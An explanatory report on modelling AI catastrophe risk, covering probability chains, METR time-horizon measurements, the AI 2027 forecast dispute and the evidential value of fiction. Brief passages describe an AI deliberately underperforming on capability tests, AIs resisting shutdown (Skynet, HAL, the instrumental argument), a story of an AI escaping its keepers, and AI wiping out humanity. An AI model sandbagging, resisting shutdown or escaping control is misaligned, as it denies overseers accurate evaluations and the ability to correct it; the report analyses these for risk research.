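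Touzet and colleagues also argue that some harms from AI are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that regulators should demand proof of this. No test can prove it, because an aircraft that climbs safely on one engine can still crash, and the analysis behind any proof could be flawed. The demand makes more sense as a requirement that a system survive particular conditions. As they acknowledge, today's AI systems can't meet even this requirement, because training produces them without anyone designing the parts, and nobody can list all the accidents they might cause.

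Reactor models have another advantage, which is that engineers can test pumps and valves many times and record how often they fail. AI companies can test what their systems are able to do, but a test score is only one input to a risk model. One proposed formula for the misuse of AI is

P(harm) = P(dangerous capability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(misuse causes harm),

where each probability again assumes the one before it. Suppose tests make the company 90% sure that a model has the capability. If the other two probabilities are 20% and 5%, the risk is 0.9%. If another expert thinks misuse has a 2% chance, the risk is 0.09%, although the test result is the same.

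In a 2025 study, Murray tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. Cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated the chance that attackers with such a model would complete a particular step of an attack. This is better than treating the model's score on these tasks as a measure of danger, because the experts have to say how a capability would help a real attacker. But they still rely on judgement to convert the score into a probability.

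Failures that occur together cause trouble in every industry. Suppose an AI company has two safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail once in 10,000 cases. If the second fails in half of the cases where the first does, both fail once in 200. This could easily happen if both safeguards were AI systems trained in much the same way. Attackers make independence even less likely, because they learn from each attempt. For example, someone whose first 100 fraudulent emails have failed will write the next one differently.

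The nearest thing in AI to the physicists' pessimistic assumptions is an inability argument. A developer assumes that criminals will get hold of a model and tries to show that it still couldn't help them do serious damage, so there is no need to estimate how likely people are to misuse it. The argument stops working once the model is capable enough to help, and it fails earlier if the tests miss a dangerous capability or the model deliberately does badly on them.

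### What the refereed papers contain

Cowen had asked for a refereed paper, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what peer-reviewed journals had published on existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 results. After they removed duplicates and papers on other subjects, 81 remained.

Calculations of probability were very common in these papers. One paper put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures look objective and make their authors look like experts who can calculate the future. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and political conditions. One exception, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argued that AI's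 growth would run into physical limits and resource shortages.

The complaint about missing conditions is a good one, and a modeller could address it by adding chip supply or government policy to the network. This may not lower the estimates, because a chip shortage might slow a dangerous project, but rivalry between countries might make its developers less careful. The complaint about numbers is weaker. Calling a catastrophe "plausible" is also a judgement about probability, and it is harder to tell when that judgement was wrong. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give numbers too much weight, but they recommend stating how uncertain each number is.

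The review can't establish how good the best models are, because it covered only peer-reviewed work. That excludes Carlsmith's 2021 report and the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place.

Researchers can measure some of the inputs to these models, including AI systems' test scores, the computing power used to train them and the cost of running them. They still have to guess how hard it will be to build powerful systems that don't seek power, whether people would notice a failure in time, and whether a serious accident would grow into a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith gave his third premise, about how hard safe systems are to build, a probability of 40%, but no measurement yet shows whether 10% or 80% would be closer to the truth. If his other figures stayed the same, 10% would give a total of 1.3% and 80% would give 10%.

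## How far can models of AI progress be trusted?

Models of AI progress describe the last few years fairly well, but several that match those years about equally closely predict very different futures. Researchers can check these forecasts by measuring what each new AI system does, which is an advantage over Carlsmith's chain of premises.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then tries every task several times, and a program fits a curve to the results:

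chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

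A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that it can work alone for 12 hours. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the measure's creators complains about this misreading and thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A model's success rate can also differ greatly between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knew the code would be faster.

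### One record, two forecasts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It also gave three doubling times, depending on where one starts counting. If the horizon goes on doubling every D days, then after a year it will be

320 × 2^(365/D) minutes.

| Trend since | Doubling time (days) | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
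| 2019 | 196.5 | about 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | about 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | about 93 hours |

The slowest trend leads to tasks that take a person two or three working days, and the fastest to tasks that take more than two working weeks, though all three trends come from the same record. The long trend is based on more models, while the short one may reflect a real change in how companies train AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It expects progress to slow once this training uses a sizable share of computing power, presumably because the share can't keep growing as fast after that. This explanation gives a causal reason to prefer one trend to another, which the dates and horizons alone can't provide.

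Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. By then the slow trend predicted a horizon of about 7 hours and the fast one about 9, but METR measured 12 hours. A forecaster who works at METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions from a month earlier looked much too conservative. However, some of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, about what the slow trend predicted. Anthropic, which makes the model, said it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 happened to be very good at.

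### Why the figures move

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its fitting program. A penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction and tests many other reasonable modelling choices.

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. In one test, the researcher changed the data to show that it had passed every task under 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The formula makes failures on very short tasks very unlikely, so fitting the few that occurred had required a flatter curve, which stayed above 50% for longer. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

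The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks on such a list are probably overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but this range is very uncertain.

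METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger problem than any of this. When it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered mostly the same models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that progress during 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original collection had just 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the rise over several years is far larger than the measurement error, but the differences between models released a few months apart often aren't.

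In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours. The forecast of 19 hours is therefore at the edge of what METR can measure, and the forecast of 93 hours is far beyond it. If a model released this November has a horizon of either length, METR won't be able to tell which by using its present tasks.

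### Ten percent less each time

The dispute over *AI 2027* concerned a bolder extrapolation. *AI 2027* is a story, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its research supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), modelled when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as a system that does the coding of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every engineer it employs.

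The simpler of their two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of human work, or 250 hours. Lifland chose 10 years, or 20,000 hours, because METR's tasks are neater than real work. Lifland gave a 45% probability to the doubling time staying constant and another 45% to it shrinking, so that "each successive doubling takes 10% less time".

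The first doubling on that curve takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. If T is the first doubling time, the time for infinitely many doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

Ten times 4.5 months is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The first n doublings take 10T × (1 − 0.9^n). From 15 minutes, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's is about 16.

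| | To 250 hours | To 20,000 hours | To infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

These times leave out AI's help with AI research, which the full model added to both curves. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, so it is reached more than two years later with steady doubling, but only eight months later on the accelerating curve. The 10% matters far more, since at 5% the horizon would take 90 months to become infinite, and at 15% it would take 30.

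In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a physicist who writes as titotal, showed that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever horizon it starts from. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays its arrival at Lifland's threshold by only about eight months. A Reddit user had tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, though they had no data for it. A chart on the *AI 2027* website used 15% instead, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the chart.

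The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the nanosecond result exposed a flaw but thought the flaw did little harm, because nobody believed that AI was at 15 nanoseconds and the acceleration was only supposed to apply from the present horizon onwards. This is a reasonable defence of the starting point. But the forecast date still depends mainly on the first doubling time and the 10%, and the forecasters chose the 10% by intuition.

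### Curves that part later

The measurements so far are too imprecise to show whether the 10% is right. For February 2026, eleven months after the starting date, steady doubling predicts an 80% horizon of about 82 minutes and the accelerating curve about 95. METR's figure of 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 is a little below both, but other reasonable ways of fitting the same results give figures up to twice as high. The predictions differ far more by the end of 2028, when the horizon is 256 hours under steady doubling and infinite under the accelerating curve.

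titotal showed the same thing by fitting two accelerating curves to METR's early data. The fits were almost equally good. One had an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. There were only 11 data points, too few to support a choice between curves with three adjustable numbers each, let alone the nine or more in the full model. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, though without endorsing any of them.

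| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's accelerating curve, with help from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

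The two fastest curves now look wrong. They put the 80% horizon at 250 hours by the middle of 2026, more than 200 times what METR had measured for Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. New data can therefore rule out a curve that departs from the others early. The remaining four give dates ranging from 2027 to never, and choosing among them requires a reason to think that one describes how AI improves.

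### Should long tasks get easier?

In its December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project gave a reason to expect the doublings in AI's time horizon to speed up. An AI much more capable than people at everything would succeed at any task a person could do, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must speed up at some point. The group also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires few new skills, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many.

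Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. Its time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of finishing, is then about 13.5 hours. Halving the error rate to 2.5% doubles the horizon to about 27 hours, so the horizon doubles steadily if the error rate halves at regular intervals. If the AI learned to notice and repair all its mistakes, the rate of fatal ones would drop to zero and the horizon would have no limit. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that something like this has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI can keep trying until the program works. Much research work is harder to check, and METR found that AI models did worse on messier tasks.

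The forecasters had doubted this argument in their original write-up. METR scores a model on how often it succeeds, not on whether it does better than people. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so even an AI that beat them at every length might have a finite horizon. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that takes a person infinite time. The AI Futures Project's argument gives some support to the idea that growth will eventually accelerate, but it doesn't show that the acceleration starts at 15 minutes or that it is 10% per doubling. In a May 2025 revision, Lifland had already let the acceleration begin later in many runs of the simulation and replaced the fixed 10% with a range.

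### What the corrections changed

The group disagreed with most of titotal's criticisms but conceded several errors and paid a $500 reward for them. The most important was a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research over time. In one example, AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. At the halfway point, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the program made it 3.06. Fixing this made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

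Another critic, Peter Johnson, also earned a reward. The corrections, together with a few changes of the group's own, moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The group's forecast moved later even though it had decided that accelerating growth, the assumption titotal attacked most, deserved more than its original 45%.

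Lifland preferred the second method, which relied even more on judgement. It added up estimates of the gaps between doing well on a test and doing the job. The write-up included a curve fitted to scores on a set of research tasks, but titotal found that the program never used the result. Lifland and Jurkovic had instead entered their own date ranges, which Lifland said the curve had "informed". Three professional forecasters used the same method with their own estimates and got a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

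### Would a journal have caught it?

Tyler Cowen, who had asked for a refereed model of AI risk in 2023, saw titotal's critique as a vindication. He wrote that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". thezvi called this absurd, arguing that strangers had examined the model in detail and the forecasters had corrected it, which is what review is for.

One reader answered that a journal's reviewers would have raised these problems before publication, and an independent editor would have decided whether the changes were good enough. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, and most of them will never read the critique. titotal had meant to ignore the model and examined it closely only because the story kept spreading, so a forecast with equally bad mistakes but fewer readers might never have had such a review.

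Cowen is probably partly right. The write-up contained almost no equations, and a referee who asked for one would soon have found the infinity. But the bug was in the program, so a referee who read only the text would have missed it. The *AI 2027* team said that hundreds of people had reviewed all or part of the story before publication, and these errors survived. A journal also couldn't have settled whether growth will accelerate, since the forecasters and titotal still disagreed after both had studied the question for months. A model can have both kinds of review.

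### Using a model that is probably wrong

titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this one, and should look for plans that would work out under many different futures. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland's example was someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. That person has to act on some view of when AI will transform the job market, even if they never put a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by a third party, likewise accepted titotal's technical points and rejected the advice.

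They are right that nobody can avoid the decision, but a model adds less to intuition when its main inputs are intuitions. If a forecaster sets an input at 10% because fast progress feels likely, then treats the resulting early date as further evidence of fast progress, they have counted the same hunch twice. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. The model can still show the student which hunch to examine. Someone who would skip law school only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 were above 40% would have skipped it based on the original figure of 55% and enrolled based on the corrected figure of 30%.

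## What can an invented story tell us about AI risk?

An invented story can describe how AI could cause a catastrophe, but the story's existence is almost no evidence that the catastrophe will happen. The steps in the story may still be sound, and readers can check them as they would check any argument. People also use stories to find gaps in their plans and to rehearse decisions.

### *The Terminator* as evidence

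More than half the time, when Yudkowsky tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argued against starting from such stories, even when people know they are invented.

Authors choose events for their effect on an audience. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly died out. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but few people would pay to see it. An author also has to pick one outcome for each event, however uncertain it is. Yudkowsky parodies a story that keeps the uncertainty, with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with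 45%.

One can put a number on how little a film proves by using the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 90% chance of somebody making a film like *The Terminator* if advanced AI is in fact dangerous, and an 85% chance if it is not. The ratio is

0.90 / 0.85 = about 1.06.

Stories about killer machines are only slightly more likely to be told if advanced AI is dangerous than if it is safe, because audiences enjoy them either way, just as they enjoyed H. G. Wells's Martians. Someone who thought it 10% likely that advanced AI is dangerous should therefore raise that estimate only to 10.5% on learning that such stories exist. Friendly robots such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* are equally weak evidence that AI will be safe.

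Yudkowsky also worried about where a story makes people start thinking. In a game of twenty questions, 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one object from about a million. After 18 answers, four objects are left, so players must rule out almost all the possibilities before they can make a sensible guess. Somebody who opens a discussion of AI by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is like a player who guesses before hearing any answers. The discussion then turns to who would win a war against robots, and nobody asks what other kinds of mind people might build.

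People can treat a story as a precedent even when they know it is fiction. Yudkowsky had heard people object that a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were citing a historical event. He once did something similar. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers would add little to intelligence, citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had the most advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was making excuses for a fictional character.

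### What the films get right

skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the comparison with *The Terminator* and points out that critics often misremember the film when they object that a real AI would have no reason to hate people. Skynet, the military computer in the film, doesn't hate people either. It attacks because it sees them as a threat after its operators panic and try to shut it down. HAL, the computer in *2001*, turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Researchers who worry about AI describe much the same mechanism, in which a system with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards.

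skluug concedes that the film gets other things wrong. Its machines never do anything very clever, so people have a fair chance against them, probably because there would otherwise be no film. A time-travelling assassin also takes up most of the plot.

This is a good defence of mentioning the film, but it doesn't make the film evidence. If a character in a novel recites a valid proof, the theorem is true because of the proof, not the novel. Whether a capable AI system would resist its operators depends on how people build and train it. skluug also suggests that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it really might. That would put the likelihood ratio a little above 1, as in the calculation, but writers have also written many stories about things that can't happen, such as the time travel in this film.

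In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Drezner explains that even experts bring up films because few events in history have threatened to end the world, and even fewer of those threats came from a new technology. For example, Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on AI, mentioned *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay about the race to build AI. The best real comparison Drezner had seen was with "gain of function" research, in which biologists give viruses new abilities.

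Drezner's explanation doesn't make fiction a substitute for the missing precedents. A novel about a flood may prompt the householder with the rainwater tank to look at her gutters, but it won't give her the record of a very heavy storm that she lacks.

### Why detail is convincing

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

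Both figures can't be right. Every future that contains an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension, so for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. Judging the more detailed version more probable is called the conjunction fallacy, and Tversky and Kahneman reported many examples in a 1983 paper. Students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to a flood on that scale that followed an earthquake in California. In another problem, students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under investigation again. On average, they ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee higher when the list gave a motive, which was to stop the employee from talking to the police. The statement "an AI kills everyone to stop them from switching it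 off" may also sound more plausible than "an AI kills everyone" because it gives a motive, but it can't be more probable.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may also have learned of a cause they wouldn't have thought of on their own. If so, the worse mistake was the estimate of 0.14%, which came from people who couldn't imagine how relations would break down. A detailed story can therefore correct an estimate that was too low as well as inflate one that was about right.

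The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that asking about frequencies instead of probabilities can make many such errors disappear, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found a similar effect when they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students made the second figure higher. When the question was how many men out of 100, only 25% did. People seem to follow the rule more easily when they picture separate individuals, but a reader absorbed in one scenario has only one future to picture.

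In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises forecasters to be wary of the word "and" and lower their estimate substantially when they see it. He also suggests that the Istanbul forecasters could have considered other reasons for a break in relations. This second suggestion matters more for AI, where a frightening story may be one of many.

### One path or twenty

The probability of a long story falls quickly. If it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, the probability of the whole story is

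0.8^10 = about 11%.

A critic can be right that a particular story of AI catastrophe is improbable even if the overall risk is high. Suppose there are twenty paths to catastrophe, each with a probability of 2%, and no two can both happen. The chance of a catastrophe is then 20 × 2% = 40%. If the critic proves that one path is impossible, the other nineteen account for 38 of the remaining 98 percentage points, so the risk falls only to about 39%.

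People who add up stories in this way can easily count the same future twice. An AI that steals money and then designs a virus is one version of an AI that designs a virus, so the two should not count as separate paths. The paths may also share a step. If all twenty require an AI to prepare for months unnoticed, then showing that people would notice would refute them all. A critic will usually learn more by looking for such a step than by looking for flaws in a single plot.

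The same arithmetic applies to reassuring stories, so a person who doubts one particular safe future has not shown that AI will end badly.

### Planning for a storm

Climate scientists have developed a way to use stories without assigning them probabilities. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018), in *Storylines*, define a storyline as a physically consistent course of past events or plausible future ones. They had become dissatisfied with calculating probabilities from large sets of climate models, because the models share some of their errors and the historical record is too short to test long forecasts directly.

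One example is a flood in the Swiss Alps. A cold front reached Switzerland on 8 October 2011 and brought heavy snow. Two days later, a warm front arrived with a narrow band of very moist air. Rain and melted snow ran off together, causing floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. Weather models failed to predict the event because they could not represent an air current inside one valley, where one side got more than three times as much rain as the other. Engineers later built a dyke to protect the tunnel.

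Researchers can ask what the same weather would do in a warmer climate. The air would carry more moisture to the mountains. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground absorbs less water but colder snow takes more heat to melt. The story lets researchers separate the extra moisture, which they understand well, from the amount of flooding, which they are less sure about. They can do this without knowing how often that weather pattern will return.

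A storyline can also start from a decision. Reports had warned since 1995 that a hurricane could flood New York's transport system, and later studies simulated particular imaginary storms. But in 2009 the city opened a new subway station at South Ferry, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it in 2012. Officials had, however, learned from the studies which tunnels were likely to flood, and they removed signalling equipment from those tunnels before the storm. Shepherd and colleagues think this may have allowed most of the subway to reopen within a week instead of a month.

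Officials didn't need a probability to decide to move the equipment, because moving it was cheap and the storm was already on its way. Someone deciding in 2005 whether to spend hundreds of millions on flood defences needed at least a rough one, to compare the cost with the damage the defences might prevent. The same distinction applies to planning for AI accidents. Hospital staff can imagine their diagnostic software failing one night, discover that nobody on duty has the authority to switch it off, and fix that at almost no cost. A story like this can't settle whether governments should halt AI development, which would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

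The Government Office for Science wrote its five scenarios to help with decisions such as whether to go ahead with an expensive plan to retrain workers. In the scenario called Slow Burn, progress in AI slows, few organisations adopt the technology and security measures contain most of the harm. A minister can ask whether the plan would still make sense in that future, and also in one where AI takes off.

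Physics limits what can happen in a climate storyline. For example, a cubic metre of air can carry only so much water. This gives climate storylines an advantage over all stories about advanced AI, because a writer who needs an AI to persuade a general or design a virus overnight faces no comparable limit.

### Finding the missing step

An author who writes events in order has to say how each one leads to the next, so readers can see where the argument skips a step. Yudkowsky has written stories to make his case, including one meant to show how a fast enough mind could escape from much slower keepers. In it, people far cleverer than us decode a message from slow-witted beings who are running our universe as a simulation. A million years pass for the people while barely three hours pass for the beings, and the people eventually break out.

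Readers objected that the people in the story have a whole universe of computing power, while an AI has only the computers its owners give it. The keepers have also never met such minds before, whereas real developers will have had years of experience with weaker AI systems, including some that misbehaved. Anyone who wants to use the story as an argument has to address these objections, though they don't prove that an AI couldn't escape.

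In 2005 Tyler Cowen, the economist who later asked for a formal model of AI risk, wrote the essay "Is a Novel a Model?". In *Stories as Context Sensitive Models*, Peterson explains Cowen's view that stories can do two things scientists normally use models for. A surprising but believable story can make readers correct their picture of how people behave, which is like adjusting a model to fit new data. An author can also set up a situation and work out what would follow. Dostoyevsky began *The Idiot* without knowing how it would end, because he wanted to find out what would happen to a completely good man in a corrupt society.

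Readers can judge Dostoyevsky's answer because they have met many people, but nobody has met a superintelligence, so their sense of what is believable is a poor test of what one would do. It is a better test of the human characters, since many readers know enough about executives and politicians to doubt that one would ignore a warning. Cowen's later demand for a formal model is also consistent with his essay. He wanted critics of AI risk to be able to change one assumption and see whether the conclusion still followed, which readers can't do with a novel.

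In their 2021 book *Storylistening*, the literary scholar Sarah Dillon and the former government science official Claire Craig go further and propose that governments gather evidence from stories alongside scientific evidence. Even an invented story can offer other points of view, help a group form an identity, model part of the world and help people anticipate the future. On this approach, *The Terminator* is poor evidence about machines but quite good evidence about people, because its success is much more probable if many people fear losing control of machines than if few do. A government that plans to use AI in hospitals has reason to know about that fear.

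### Choosing without probabilities

Some researchers think that people normally use stories to decide when nobody can work out the odds. In *A story can be more useful than maths*, the economist John Kay complains that people who don't think in probabilities are called irrational. He and Mervyn King have also pointed out that nobody could have discussed the probability of the wheel being invented before it was, because describing it would have meant inventing it.

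Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, offer a psychological account of such decisions. They contrast it with the standard theory, using a burglar outside a house. He gives himself a 20% chance of getting caught, which he values at −8, and an 80% chance of getting away, which he values at 3:

0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8.

The total is above zero, so he breaks in. Johnson and colleagues ask where a real burglar would get these numbers. They think people instead settle on a story that explains what they can see, use it to imagine what would happen next, and act on how the imagined future makes them feel. A burglar might see dark windows, decide that the family is on holiday, imagine walking out with the silver, and break in because he likes the thought. People also pick up parts of their stories from others, so a whole society can share a story.

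The theory drew 27 commentaries, and some critics wanted to keep probabilities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston suggested a way to describe stories in terms of probability. Jinich-Diamant and Christov-Moore argued that uncertainty is a matter of degree, and that people with little evidence rely more on their prior beliefs. They also thought the theory used probabilities implicitly, since according to it people prefer simple explanations because these seem likelier. Greco pointed out that supporters of probability can also explain the use of rules of thumb.

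In their reply, *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett argued that people can judge one thing more likely than another without having a number for either. If you see one bag with many black marbles and another with only a few, you can tell without counting which is more likely to produce a black one. They consider another pandemic more plausible than a nuclear war that ends civilisation, though they think nobody can calculate the probability of either.

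This answers the charge of using hidden probabilities, but a ranking often isn't enough for a decision. A government with money to spend on only one of these dangers needs some idea of how much likelier a pandemic is, so that it can weigh that against the greater harm of the war. The conjunction rule also applies without numbers, so it is a mistake to rank an invasion together with a diplomatic break as likelier than a diplomatic break.

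Johnson and colleagues aim to explain how people make decisions, and they doubt that anyone could produce a general theory of how people should make them. They think people's stories work reasonably well because people revise them when acting on them turns out badly, and because societies tend to keep the stories that work. This is plausible for careers and marriages, where people can recover from a bad choice and warn their friends, but it is much less reassuring about a catastrophe that could happen only once.

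### How *AI 2027* was written

Most invented stories about AI were not meant as forecasts, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as one, with "predictive accuracy" as their stated goal. They wrote the events up to the middle of 2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on extrapolated trends, comments from experts and wargames, in which people play the parts of companies and governments.

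The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025 but increasingly useful for AI research. During 2027, they go from fully automating the company's coding to superintelligence. Like Dostoyevsky, the forecasters say they weren't aiming for a particular ending. In the first ending they reached, AI wipes out humanity. They then wrote a more hopeful branch, in which people slow AI development, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

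In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that vague statements are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but he thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. This is a fair answer to the objection based on the conjunction rule, as long as readers don't take the whole story as the prediction.

Many readers of AI 2027 took at least its date as a prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less. Then 2027 is the best guess for a story, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. A report could have given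 a probability for each year, but the team had to choose one year for their story.

US Vice President JD Vance referred to the story in an interview in May 2025, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on an article in *The Guardian*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as fiction. Malcolm Murray, who works on managing AI risks, argued more specifically that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. Murray's objection is easier to test than Marcus's, because the story gives dates for some of the changes.

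### Comparing the story with events

In February 2026 the forecasters compared the first part of their story with what had happened. They estimated the pace of each measure as a percentage of its pace in the scenario, so 100% meant exactly on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives these results, among others.

| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
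| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents as personal assistants | struggle to become popular | struggled to become popular |

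Overall, they estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the story's pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule. In the story, AI's rapid rise to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the rise would begin after about 32 months, near the end of 2027, and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

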